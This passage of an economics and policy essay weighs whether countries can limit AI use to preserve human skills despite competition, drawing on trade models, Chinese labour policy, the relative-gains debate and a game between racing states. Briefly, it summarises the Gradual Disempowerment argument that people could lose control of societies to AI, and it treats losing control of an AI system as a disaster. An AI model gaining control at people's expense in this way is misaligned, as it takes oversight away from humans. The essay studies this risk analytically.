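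The example also assumes that each country's knowledge stays at home, but textbooks and journals cross borders. If both countries drew on one common stock, eroded by their average use of AI, then with d at 0.5 the protected country would produce 1.03 and the rival 1.38. The rival would stay ahead in the long run partly because of the protected country's restraint. The protected country would gain almost nothing from the cap, since without it both countries would produce 1.0. Real knowledge is somewhere between these cases. Anyone can read a published finding, but the judgment of an experienced surgeon or toolmaker passes mostly to the people who work alongside them. A country therefore has the best chance of keeping the benefits when it protects such practical skills.

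### How competition could undo the protection

Competition could undo a country's efforts to protect human skill in four ways. Its citizens could use foreign AI, its firms and skilled people could leave, its government could drop the policy under pressure from other states, or cheaper foreign goods and services could put its skilled workers out of work.

Foreign AI is the most immediate problem for a cap on accuracy, because a cap on domestic models doesn't stop people from using a better chatbot abroad. In 2023, Italians quickly looked for ways around a chatbot block, and a government can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But a cap still helps when some people evade it. In the example with d at 0.5 and separate stocks of knowledge, suppose a fifth of the people secretly use the best foreign AI. General knowledge then settles at 0.8, compared with 0.875 under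 full compliance and 0.5 with no cap, so the cap keeps four fifths of its benefit. However, each evader produces a third more than someone who complies, which tempts others to evade the cap too. Schools, hospitals and licensed firms are easier to supervise than people at home.

The supplier's government may also object. In *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World*, Leicht argues that the Trump administration will not tolerate extensive foreign regulation of American AI developers. He expects it to defend them with its leverage over trade, military support and, eventually, access to AI. He thinks only the United States can regulate AI's effect on jobs without risking such retaliation. But Washington has a much clearer reason to object to a rule that forces an American company to sell a worse model than to one on how a country's own medical students take their exams.

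Firms could leave if the limit makes them uncompetitive. Leicht points out that Europe's weakness in technology did not spoil the rest of its economy, but he expects AI to matter in most industries, so a country without frontier AI would be behind in nearly everything. A rival whose own experts were disappearing would also have a strong reason to hire experts the protected country had paid to train. Fetzer conjectures, without data, that something like this has already happened to British skilled trades, because employers have less reason to train people who can easily take their skills elsewhere. Governments can reduce this loss by attaching conditions to training. Singapore, for instance, requires doctors whose education it has subsidised to work there for several years.

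Pressure from other states could lead a government to abandon its policy of protecting human skill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Governments have had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights because they needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, much as governments that live off oil depend less on their citizens. A state that kept people in charge of its defence, economic planning and regulation could also be at a disadvantage against one that handed more power to AI.

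The argument is theoretical, and its force depends on AI doing nearly everything better than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A ministry benefits from keeping people as long as they still catch errors that AI misses. Pressure from rivals would be strongest in missile defence, where seconds matter, and weak in family courts, where no foreign state gains from a faster verdict.

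Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government supports people whose work AI has replaced, those people become dependent on it and lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers. A policy that keeps people's skills in use avoids some of this problem, since they still have something the state needs. To track whether human influence is falling, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

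### How trade can end the learning of a skill

Cheaper foreign goods can end a skill even if nobody in the country ever uses AI. People learn many skills by doing a job, and they stop learning when customers buy from somebody else. Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, set this out in a model that he credits to earlier work by Paul Krugman. There are two goods, and skill at making each one grows according to

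(dh/dt)/h = δ × u

Here h is the country's skill at making a good, u is the share of its workforce that makes it, and δ is how fast people learn from the work, which is higher for one of the goods. The skill is shared across the whole industry, so no single firm counts the learning as a benefit when it decides what to make.

Under free trade, each country makes only the good at which it is relatively better. Its workers stop making the other good, so they no longer improve at it. Foreign producers of that good become more skilled every year, so returning to it becomes harder.

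Suppose the goods are software and tourism. Skill in software grows 5 percent a year if everyone works in it, and skill in tourism grows 1 percent. The country's workers can produce one unit of either, but a unit of tourism sells for as much as 1.25 units of software on the world market. Tourism pays 25 percent more, so everyone moves into it. If buyers switch readily between the goods (an elasticity of substitution of 2), software gets about 2 percent a year cheaper relative to tourism as the rest of the world learns. After ten years of this, and of 1 percent annual growth in the country's own tourism skill, tourism pays almost 70 percent more. The gap nearly triples even if the country's software skill stays constant, and in reality that skill would decline as programmers retire.

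Temporary protection could have prevented this. If the government had subsidised software enough to keep everyone working in it, the country's software skill would have grown by 5 percent a year, 3 percentage points faster than the relative price was falling. After about seven and a half years, software would have paid more than tourism without any subsidy. Lucas describes the same possibility, in which a country closes its borders until the protected industry can compete and no longer needs protection.

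AI could overturn that result. If it raises the rest of the world's software productivity by 15 percent a year, software gets about 7 percent a year cheaper relative to tourism, and a country whose programmers improve by 5 percent a year without AI never catches up. The subsidy has to grow every year. In this model, temporary protection works only when the protected workers improve faster than the price of their product falls. A country that wanted to preserve unaided skill in a fast-automating export industry would have to subsidize that industry permanently.

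Lucas was cautious about drawing policy lessons from his model. With different starting skills, closing the borders pushes a country in the opposite direction, and the country permanently loses access to the good that offers more learning. He also thought the model exaggerated how firmly trade fixes each country's role, because new products keep appearing and people eventually learn less from old ones.

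Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease*, used the same idea to show that a temporary shock can have permanent effects. A country that exports a lot of gas for some years may see its wages and currency rise until its manufacturers can't compete. Foreign manufacturers keep learning in the meantime, so the industry does not come back when the gas money ends. The "narrow moving band" is the opposite strategy, in which a government protects a few industries at a time until they can compete, then moves on to others. Cheap foreign AI could act like the gas boom. If a few years of underpriced AI services ended the training of translators or junior programmers, the teachers would not come back when the price rose.

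Some historical evidence supports the theory. The Napoleonic Wars, from 1803 to 1815, shielded some regions of the French Empire from British trade more than others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-shielded regions added more mechanised cotton spinning and kept their advantage in spinning long after the wars. Their industry also produced more value per person, but only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

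The French case is a poor model for a country that wants to preserve skills by keeping machines out, because the protected regions learned to use the new machines while they were shielded from British competition. Juhász also told the American Economic Association (2017) that arguments for protecting young industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier", and that companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily. If her findings support any limit, it is one that shields a country's own AI users while they learn. Krugman's gas boom is closer to the worry about losing skills, because it concerns expertise that a country already has.

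Trade has much less effect on skills that are used locally. An electrician in Osaka doesn't compete with one in Texas, and a school in Lyon loses no pupils when Chinese schools adopt AI. A foreign rival can undercut an accountant or a programmer more easily, and AI is extending that competition to advice that once required an office visit. So a government could protect skill in teaching, nursing and surgery for a long time with only a modest loss of competitiveness, but it would struggle to do the same in software.

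### Schools and training

Limiting AI in schools avoids most of the competitive problem, because schoolwork doesn't compete with foreign products. The main disadvantage comes later, if school leavers are slow to learn the tools that foreign workers already use. If they needed three months to catch up, they would lose about 0.6 percent of a 40-year career, and a small gain in understanding would outweigh that. The loss would be larger if people who start late never become as good with AI, but no study has yet followed people long enough to test this.

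Pupils can still use a foreign chatbot at home. But having them do more of their work in class would prevent most of the copying, and it requires no control over AI companies.

Schools can't give students a reason to use a skill after they graduate. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. A student who thinks AI will do all the programming in ten years may not study programming, even if her school restricts AI use. Fewer skilled people then make firms more eager to automate, which confirms the expectation. Limiting AI use during training therefore works best if jobs will still need the skill.

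Leicht gives a reason to end such limits when the training ends. He argues that workers who use AI well are harder to replace with AI agents, since an agent has to outperform the worker and the tool together. If a country slows the spread of AI among its workers, he says, autonomous agents or foreign workers with AI will outcompete them more easily later. The argument is weaker for beginners, who have not yet learned their trade.

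### Licensed professions

Licensing bodies already control who may practise medicine or law, and they can require unaided practice without AI companies' cooperation. Kallel and El Louadi distinguish between people putting less effort into each task and people no longer doing a whole kind of work, and think the second matters more for a collapse. Licensing mainly guards against the second, since it keeps a minimum number of qualified people in the field. It does less to stop a qualified doctor from accepting whatever the software suggests.

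A rule requiring doctors to do one colonoscopy in ten without AI would target that habit. By the trial averages Zhou cites, it would lower the share of examinations in which they find growths from 44.7 to 43.9 percent. That would be a loss to some patients, so the rule is worth having only if it prevents a larger loss of skill. The Polish results suggest it might, but the Norwegian results do not. For X-rays or written cases, a hospital could avoid most of the loss to patients by having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

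Foreign competitors can do little to undermine these rules, because a clinic abroad can't examine a patient in this country and a foreign lawyer can't appear in a local court without permission. But patients can still ask a foreign chatbot about their symptoms. If they stop seeing a doctor for simple problems, trainees lose the easy cases they used to learn on, and licensing rules can't bring those cases back.

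### A reserve for emergencies

A country could also let AI do most of the work and pay a small group to keep the skills to do it without AI. By the late 2000s, the United States Navy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It started again in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disable satellite navigation. A foreign supply of AI can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when an American order cut off Anthropic's newest models. A country that kept such a group would give up little speed, unlike one that relies on people for its main defences.

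A government can value the reserve of skilled people roughly as it would value insurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in 20 chance each year of losing AI services for a month, and that skilled people could save a quarter of the output at risk. The expected saving is 0.05 × 1/12 × 0.25, or about 0.1 percent of a year's output, so a reserve that cost less than that would pay for itself. A war would raise both the chance of losing the services and the damage.

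A small reserve can preserve a surprising amount of a profession's general knowledge, but far less than the whole profession would. In the earlier example based on Acemoglu and colleagues' law of motion, if 5 percent of people kept up their old effort and everyone else stopped, the stock of general knowledge would settle at about 0.29 instead of 1. The community's understanding would then be right 41 percent of the time instead of 68. If 20 percent kept up their effort, it would be right 54 percent of the time.

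The people in a reserve also need to practise on real cases, or they will have certificates but no recent experience. Armed forces solve this problem with exercises. Hospitals and power companies could rotate staff through periods of unaided work, which would spread the skill more widely than a permanent reserve would.

### Taxes on automation

Taxes could slow automation without banning it. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms that employ people face minimum wages, social contributions and income taxes, while AI has few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 for a task, including $30 in tax, and AI does the task for $80. The firm chooses AI, although the worker would be $10 cheaper if neither were taxed. A $30 tax on AI would raise its price to $110, so the firm would keep the worker.

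But a foreign firm whose AI is not taxed can still sell the finished service for $80. If customers switch to it, the worker loses the job anyway and the government collects nothing. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) call this movement of activity between jurisdictions leakage and count it among the main limits of AI taxes. They warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to seek out the places with the lowest rates, including abroad.

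How much AI use escapes a tax depends on what the government taxes. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It applies to computing within the state, so a company can avoid it by serving the same customers from a data centre elsewhere. A tax on AI services sold to residents is harder to escape because it applies wherever the computers are. Many countries already apply sales taxes to foreign streaming services this way. Even that tax doesn't reach AI used abroad to make an imported product, and customs officers can't tell how much of an architect's drawing came from AI.

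A tax can therefore protect workers in local services much better than workers in export industries, as Lucas's model suggests. Its revenue can also pay for training, which might protect skill more effectively than making AI more expensive. Leicht doubts that countries other than the United States will have much to tax. He expects most AI profits to go to American companies, and much of the remaining income to shift from wages to corporate profits, which are taxed more lightly. A tax on sales to residents would avoid part of this problem, though the US government might treat it as an attack on American companies. Faivre and Cen also point out that AI use is hard to define and measure.

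### What China is protecting

Rivals also have to consider how automation affects their own workers. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, published its ruling in the case of a quality supervisor named Zhou, who had checked the output of AI models until the models took over his work. His employer offered him a lower job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger. According to Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, the court held that replacement by AI was not such a change. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a man who collected map data, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and so could not pass the risk on to him. KIOS's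 *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports several such disputes across Chinese cities.

In October the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with 18 tasks for making AI friendlier to employment. They direct officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving high-impact AI projects (Zhang and Fan, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, 2026). The assessments apply in fields where companies need permission to enter the market. The guidelines also encourage firms to set up an "unemployment buffer period" in which they warn and retrain staff (Rai, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, 2026). Officials are to manage the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries and give priority to dangerous jobs and those with too few workers (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's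 Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

China is still promoting AI in general. The same guidelines support the AI Plus programme and call for more AI training at universities. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Much of the plan encourages firms to act rather than requiring them to. It covers jobs, incomes and retraining, but does not ask people to keep doing work unaided to maintain their skills. The Hangzhou court's ruling likewise protected Zhou's contract but not his skills.

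The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in The Korea Times, argues that China is slowing its rollout of AI because people who lose their jobs there have little to fall back on. Public social spending is about 10 percent of the economy, less than half the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He also cites reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles after a mass failure of robotaxis in Wuhan, where taxi drivers had long asked the authorities to slow the technology. The failure alone would have been reason enough to stop, so the episode is weaker evidence of concern for jobs than the court rulings.

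The objection is weaker against a cautious rival in the short run, because the rival's initial lead is smaller, but stronger in the long run, because the rival is harder to overtake. In the worked example, a rival that used AI at 0.8 instead of 1 would start ahead by only 1.8 to 1.5. But it would also lose less of its own knowledge, so it would keep its lead for any d up to about 0.39, compared with 0.31 for a rival that used AI at 1. A protected country gains most in the long run against a rival that automates recklessly, which is also the most dangerous rival in the short run.

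Europe has protected workers for much longer, with mixed results. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that competition pushes each firm to use higher productivity to produce more, even if all of them would be better off with shorter hours. He concludes that European labour protections have only partly overridden this pressure, with drawbacks, and have eroded over time. Yet research he cites attributes most of the difference in working hours between Europe and the United States to European labour rules. Those rules have survived decades of open trade, so competition doesn't quickly undo every protection that makes a country's firms less competitive.

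Frey would protect workers rather than particular jobs. He favours Denmark's system, in which firms can dismiss people fairly easily but the state pays generous unemployment benefits and retrains them. Research he cites found that English counties that spent more per person on poor relief had fewer riots as the economy industrialised, which fits his view that insurance makes workers more willing to accept machines. Such a system would help a country keep up with its rivals, but it would do little to preserve a skill that nobody practises any more. The government would have to pay people to keep practising the few skills the country can't do without, even when a machine is cheaper.

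## Competitive position and social welfare as different standards

Competitive position is how a country stands relative to its rivals in income, technology or military power. Social welfare is how well its own people live, whatever its rank. A government that pays surgeons to keep doing work a machine does more cheaply accepts a slightly lower national income in exchange for preserving their skill, and rivals that skip the expense will overtake it in some rankings. Step 6 of the competitive argument assumes that this loss of rank is what matters, rather than the effect on social welfare.

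Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One limits AI and grows 2 percent a year, while its rival grows 4 percent. After 20 years the rival is 2.19 times as rich as it was at the start. The country that limited AI is about two thirds as rich as its rival, but its people are still 49 percent richer than they were.

That doesn't show that the limit was a good idea, because the country might have done better without it. If it would otherwise have grown 3 percent a year, it would be 1.81 times as rich after 20 years, so the limit has cost it about 18 percent of its income. This loss of welfare would be just as large if the rival had not grown at all. Citizens have to decide whether the skills or safety they kept are worth 18 percent of their income. The rival's growth matters to that decision only if the rival's wealth affects them.

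### Krugman on competitiveness

There was a similar dispute about trade in the 1990s. President Bill Clinton compared each nation to a big corporation in a global marketplace, and Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, blamed European unemployment on a lack of competitiveness with the United States and Japan. In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) replied that the leading nations do not compete economically with each other to any important degree.

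In "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession" (1994), Paul Krugman argued that a company goes out of business if it can't pay its workers and suppliers, but a country does not. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost purely rivals, since Pepsi's workers buy very little Coke. Countries buy a great deal from each other, so higher productivity in Japan mainly raises Japanese wages, and it may give Americans better or cheaper imports.

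Krugman accepted that a country could in principle get poorer by losing to foreign competitors. If it had to keep cutting its export prices to sell abroad, it could afford fewer imports, however productive its workers were. He tested whether this had happened in the United States by comparing two measures per hour worked. Real GNP measures what Americans produce, and command GNP measures what they can buy with it, including imports. From 1959 to 1973 the two grew at almost the same rate, 1.85 and 1.87 percent a year. From 1973 to 1990 they grew by 0.73 and 0.65 percent a year. Slower growth in domestic productivity accounted for 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power. The gap of 0.08 points a year between the two measures after 1973 adds up to only about 1.4 percent of income over 17 years.

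He also accused his opponents of careless arithmetic. The economist Lester Thurow had blamed a 6 percent fall in American wages on trade deficits, which Thurow said had pushed a million people out of manufacturing jobs that paid 30 percent more than service jobs. Those workers were less than 1 percent of the workforce, so on Thurow's own figures their move to service jobs would have lowered the average wage by less than 0.3 percent.

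ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation policy, answered that a country that refuses to believe it is in a race is sure to lose it. It pointed to lost American manufacturing jobs, a large trade deficit and 10 percent unemployment, but the 2008 financial crisis is a more obvious cause of the unemployment. An essay in The New York Review of Books made a narrower and better point, that foreign trade restrictions can lower a country's living standards, so it can be worth trying to remove them. Hay (2012), in *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, argued that policy-makers never understood competitiveness in quite the way Krugman assumed.

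Although Krugman's figures are more than 30 years old, and AI may expose many services to foreign competition for the first time, his distinction between status and income still applies. He conceded that countries are always rivals "for status and power", but pointed out that losing status to Japan was very different from losing income to it. Trump does not make clear whether he means status or income when he says that "whoever wins AI wins".

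### Relative and absolute gains

Power matters more in security than in trade, because a rival that gets stronger can use its strength against you. Two schools in international relations disagree about how far this prevents cooperation. Liberal institutionalists emphasise that states can cooperate when each ends up better off (an absolute gain). Realists answer that a state also considers whether the other side will gain more (a relative gain). *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) defended the realist view and argued that the liberals had misunderstood it. Kenneth Waltz, a realist quoted in Open University's *China and the USA*, held that even large gains for both sides won't lead them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new capabilities.

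Robert Powell thought the two schools were arguing about the wrong thing, and used a simple game-theoretic model to recast the problem in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post for students, explains the idea by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by their different markets. Similarly, states may all want to be safe and well off, but only those with a dangerous neighbour will act as if they cared about their lead. On this view, a state's circumstances explain its concern for relative gains, which can change when the danger does.

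Duncan Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A state that makes a deal with one rival may fall slightly behind that rival but move ahead of everyone else. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments, and Snidal offered an additional proof that did not depend on those assumptions. His result is of limited help in AI, where the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that each mostly watches the other.

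The blog post raises a harder objection to the liberal side. When two states divide something fixed, such as a disputed territory, one side's gain is always the other's loss. The same is true of some things countries want from AI, such as the largest share of a market or the final say over a technical standard. But both countries can use a new drug or a better way to teach reading.

### One formula for both standards

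A government that cares about both standards values an outcome at

V = w + θ(w − w*)

Here w is the welfare of a government's own people, w* is the welfare of the rival's people, and θ (theta) is the weight the government puts on its lead. A government with θ = 0 cares only about its own people's welfare. With θ = 1, it values one more unit of lead as much as one more unit of its people's welfare.

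Suppose a limit on AI raises the country's own welfare by 1 and the rival's by 4, perhaps because the rival's companies win customers abroad. V then changes by 1 + θ(1 − 4), or 1 − 3θ, so the limit is worth adopting only if θ is below one third. The threshold differs for other policies.

| Policy | Own welfare | Rival's welfare | Worth adopting if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that helps the rival more | +1 | +4 | θ is below 1/3 |
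| Limit that leaves the rival unaffected | +1 | 0 | always |
| Limit that hurts the country and helps the rival | −1 | +4 | never |
| Export ban that hurts the rival more | −1 | −4 | θ is above 1/3 |

The table assumes that θ is zero or more. The second row fits many use limits, such as rules for school examinations, since a rival gains almost nothing when foreign pupils learn more. Opponents of a limit describe the third row when they say the limit will reduce income and help China. In that case the limit already fails on welfare, so the lead is irrelevant.

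The fourth row describes a government that gives up some of its own income to hold a rival back. Economists call a policy "beggar-thy-neighbour" if it benefits one country at the expense of others. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) gives American restrictions on China's access to chips, data and capital as an extreme example, and warns that such policies reduce trust between nations. A government could defend chip controls with a high θ, or it could say that they protect its own people from attack, which is a claim about w.

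In the growth example, both countries started with a welfare of 1, so V was 1. Twenty years later, V for the slower country was 1.49 − 0.70θ. A government that set the weight θ above about 0.69 would conclude that the country was worse off than before, although its people's incomes had risen by about half.

Snidal's point also fits into the formula if w* is the average welfare of all the other countries. If there are four others and only one of them gains 4, the average rises by 1, the same as the country's own gain, so its lead doesn't change and the limit is worth adopting whatever θ is. If all four gain 4, the threshold is one third again. θ can also be negative. At −0.5, V is the average of the two countries' welfare, which is the standard someone who cared equally about both peoples would use.

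### What sets the weight

If Powell is right, governments do not simply choose θ. It depends on how dangerous it is to fall behind, and a rough calculation can show how large it should be. Let p be the chance of a war, L the welfare lost in a defeat, and s the amount by which each unit of lost lead raises the chance of defeat. Then

θ = p × s × L

Suppose welfare starts at 100, the chance of war is 10 percent, defeat would cost 50, and each unit of lost lead makes defeat in that war 1 percentage point more likely. Then θ is 0.05. The limit that gives the country 1 and its rival 4 widens the gap by 3, which has an expected cost of 0.15, so the limit is worth adopting. If each unit instead made defeat 10 points more likely, θ would be 0.5 and the expected cost would be 1.5, so the limit would not be worth adopting. These numbers are invented, but they show that a disagreement about θ is often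 a disagreement about s. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive, in effect assumes a very high s. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through armies and factories assumes a low one.

The chance of war may depend on how a government treats its rival. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that security worries would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because there were several major powers and alliances could shift. That reason is weaker in a contest between two countries, but his argument that states must consider how far economic conflict makes a potential threat worse still applies. In the example, suppose the country already had a 30 percent chance of losing a war. A hostile policy that raised the chance of war from 10 to 12 percent would add an expected loss of 0.3, twice the loss from the wider gap that the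 limit causes.

Dependence is a second reason to care about a lead. If one country relies on another much more than the other relies on it, the supplier can threaten to cut it off. The Open University course cites Chinese and American worries about oil supplies. The American order that suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 had a similar effect on their foreign users. Because this danger concerns particular goods, a country can often reduce it by building up alternatives to them while keeping its limits on other things.

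Ideology affects θ too, because people care which country is ahead. Hardly anyone in Ottawa thinks Canada is worse off whenever the American economy grows. Bessent's remark about "the good guys or the bad guys" shows that he puts far more weight on a lead over China. Part of that weight comes from fear that an authoritarian state would impose its rules on others, which is again a prediction about welfare. The rest is a preference for rank or for the success of one's own system, and no calculation can show that this preference is mistaken. But political leaders may hold it more strongly than the citizens who bear the consequences.

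*Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that how much decision-makers cared about relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. They also often followed other rules, such as aiming for an equal split.

### When lost position lowers welfare

Someone who defends a limit on AI because it makes people's lives better can accept that it will also shrink the country's lead. Opponents therefore have to show not only that the lead will shrink, but also that this would harm the country's own people more than the limit helps them. In January 2025, Trump issued an executive order that made American AI dominance official policy "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order presents dominance as a means, so its supporters also need to show that dominance serves those ends.

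A smaller lead can lower welfare through trade. If a rival's AI lowers the price of a country's exports, the country can buy less with what it earns. The loss is roughly the share of output it exports times the fall in the relative price of those exports. Suppose a limit is worth 1 percent of national income to the people it protects, and the rival's progress cuts that relative price by 5 percent. A country that exports a tenth of its output loses 0.5 percent and should keep the limit, but one that exports half loses 2.5 percent and should drop it. If the rival's AI mainly makes imports cheaper, however, both countries gain from it. The trade loss counts against the limit only if the rival would have made less progress without the limit.

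Losing position also lowers welfare if it invites attack or lets a supplier dictate terms. An honest case for a limit has to include these risks in w. A government that has done so should not add θ for the same risks, because that would count them twice. Any remaining weight would reflect only a wish to be ahead.

### The best pace without a rival

A country that cares only about welfare need not adopt AI slowly. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models how fast a country should adopt AI when nobody knows whether it is harmful. The model has two periods and a single planner, with no rival country. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. The planner discounts the second period by δ.

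In the model, the planner finds out whether AI is harmful only by using it. Wider use makes any harm more likely to come to light, and full use is certain to reveal it. If the country can easily stop using AI, it should adopt fully at once as long as

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its equations lead to a plus. If b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9, the limit on μ is about 49 percent, compared with 33 percent without the chance to learn. A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may still adopt it, because it is worth risking one bad period to find out.

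With the same numbers and a 30 percent chance of harm, the planner should adopt AI fully at once if adoption is reversible, but only to about 59 percent if it is irreversible. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had earlier found a reason to delay. In their model, as Gans describes it, people learn about the harm as time passes, whether or not they use AI, so by waiting they gain information and avoid mistakes they can't undo.

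Adding a rival to Gans's model can make waiting more attractive. If the rival adopts AI at once and its experience shows whether the technology is harmful, the cautious country learns this without taking the risk. With a 30 percent chance of harm, waiting is worth 0.63, because there is a 70 percent chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is weighted at 0.9. Irreversible adoption at the best rate is worth about 0.28. If the country could easily reverse course, adopting at once would be worth 0.73, more than waiting. So a country can benefit from being behind if the harm is hard to undo and it can see the harm to its rival. Loss of skill may be hard to undo, but it may also take many years to appear, and a government might hide it.

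### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a group of economists called for action on AI without mentioning any rival. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and the first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reprints the whole statement, which is only a few sentences long. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and could displace many workers. It applies a welfare standard, calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Krugman signed it, and so did economists who usually disagree with him, such as Tyler Cowen.

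Acemoglu also signed the statement. He said that the current focus on artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, so redirecting AI should come first. The economics blogger Noah Smith held back because the statement does not name any policies, and he wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026) that he would like to know exactly what the actions are. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* offered a different version, in which governments would build the ability to respond quickly to problems and would not try to steer AI in advance.

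The sharpest critic was John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution. In a Cato Institute podcast, he said that anyone proposing regulation should first identify a market failure, meaning a reason private decisions lead to a bad result, and then show that regulation would fix it. He thought the signatories had done neither. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse does include a market failure, because people ignore how much their learning benefits others. Nobody has yet shown that this failure is large in practice, so Cochrane's demand for evidence is still fair.

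Cochrane also made the competitive argument, but he based it on welfare. He said Americans can slow AI at home but not in China, and he welcomed this because competition between countries stops governments from blocking a technology to protect old businesses. He compared such blocking to China's decision in the 1400s to give up its ocean-going ships, which he said is why he speaks English and not Chinese. The example is weak, because China remained one of the world's largest economies for centuries afterwards and Britain's rise had many other causes.

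His main point is stronger. If most limits on technology protect taxi firms and other insiders, a rival that punishes those limits benefits the public. But competition also punishes limits that help people, so his argument works only if harmful limits outnumber helpful ones. He gave several examples of harmful limits, including Europe's limits on genetically modified food, but he did not count the helpful ones.

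### Who gains from the race argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks that talk of a race with China mainly serves American AI companies. It traces the argument to the mid-2010s. Industry used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. More recently, companies have also used it to ask for support, as when OpenAI argued that wider rights to train AI on copyrighted material were a matter of national security. AI Now adds that the government may be unwilling to let a company fail if it seems essential to national security.

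Lobbyists cited competition with China to oppose both privacy laws and caps on compute, even though a privacy law does much less to slow frontier research. Krugman (1994) noticed something similar in the rhetoric of competitiveness, which he said let leaders justify hard choices or avoid them. Delors, for example, could blame foreign competition for unemployment without criticising Europe's welfare states.

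Still, an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. A shipbuilder who calls for a bigger navy may be right about the enemy's fleet. AI Now's history shows that companies had a motive to exaggerate, but it can't show how long the American lead is or what China would do with a lead of its own.

A company's self-interest should make people more careful about claims they can't check, such as its private estimate of how much a rule would cost it. But self-interest doesn't always lead companies to the same position. Nvidia and Oracle opposed strict controls on chip exports, although those controls were meant to keep the United States ahead. In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies supported a slowdown, and politicians made the argument about China. Cochrane is also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. He said a company that has spent $100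 billion on a model that will be out of date in months wants rules that keep new competitors out.

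## Restraint as a game between states

Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his plan to slow AI was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Chinese officials face the same problem with the United States. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can help show when holding back first is a mistake and when it makes sense whatever the rival does.

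### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong countries each decide, once, whether to race for more capable AI or to hold back. If they make the same choice, they share the gains and get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Racing can also cause a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, which wipes out the gains and costs each country D. The chance of a disaster is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do.

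If the rival races, a country can expect

- 5(1 − p2) − p2 × D from racing
- −p1 × D from holding back

If the rival holds back, it can expect

- 10(1 − p1) − p1 × D from racing
- 5 from holding back

The table gives one country's expected results when p2 is 0.2.

| p1 | D | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
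| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 4 | −5 | −6 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 5 | 1 | −7.5 | −6 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 7 | −2.5 | −6 |

With p1 at 0.1 and D below 40, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When D is 20, racing gets a country 7 instead of 5 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if its rival races. So both countries race and get 0, although they would have got 5 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what opponents of a unilateral limit usually have in mind. When D is above 40, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because racing would add 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster whose harm far outweighs the gain from racing.

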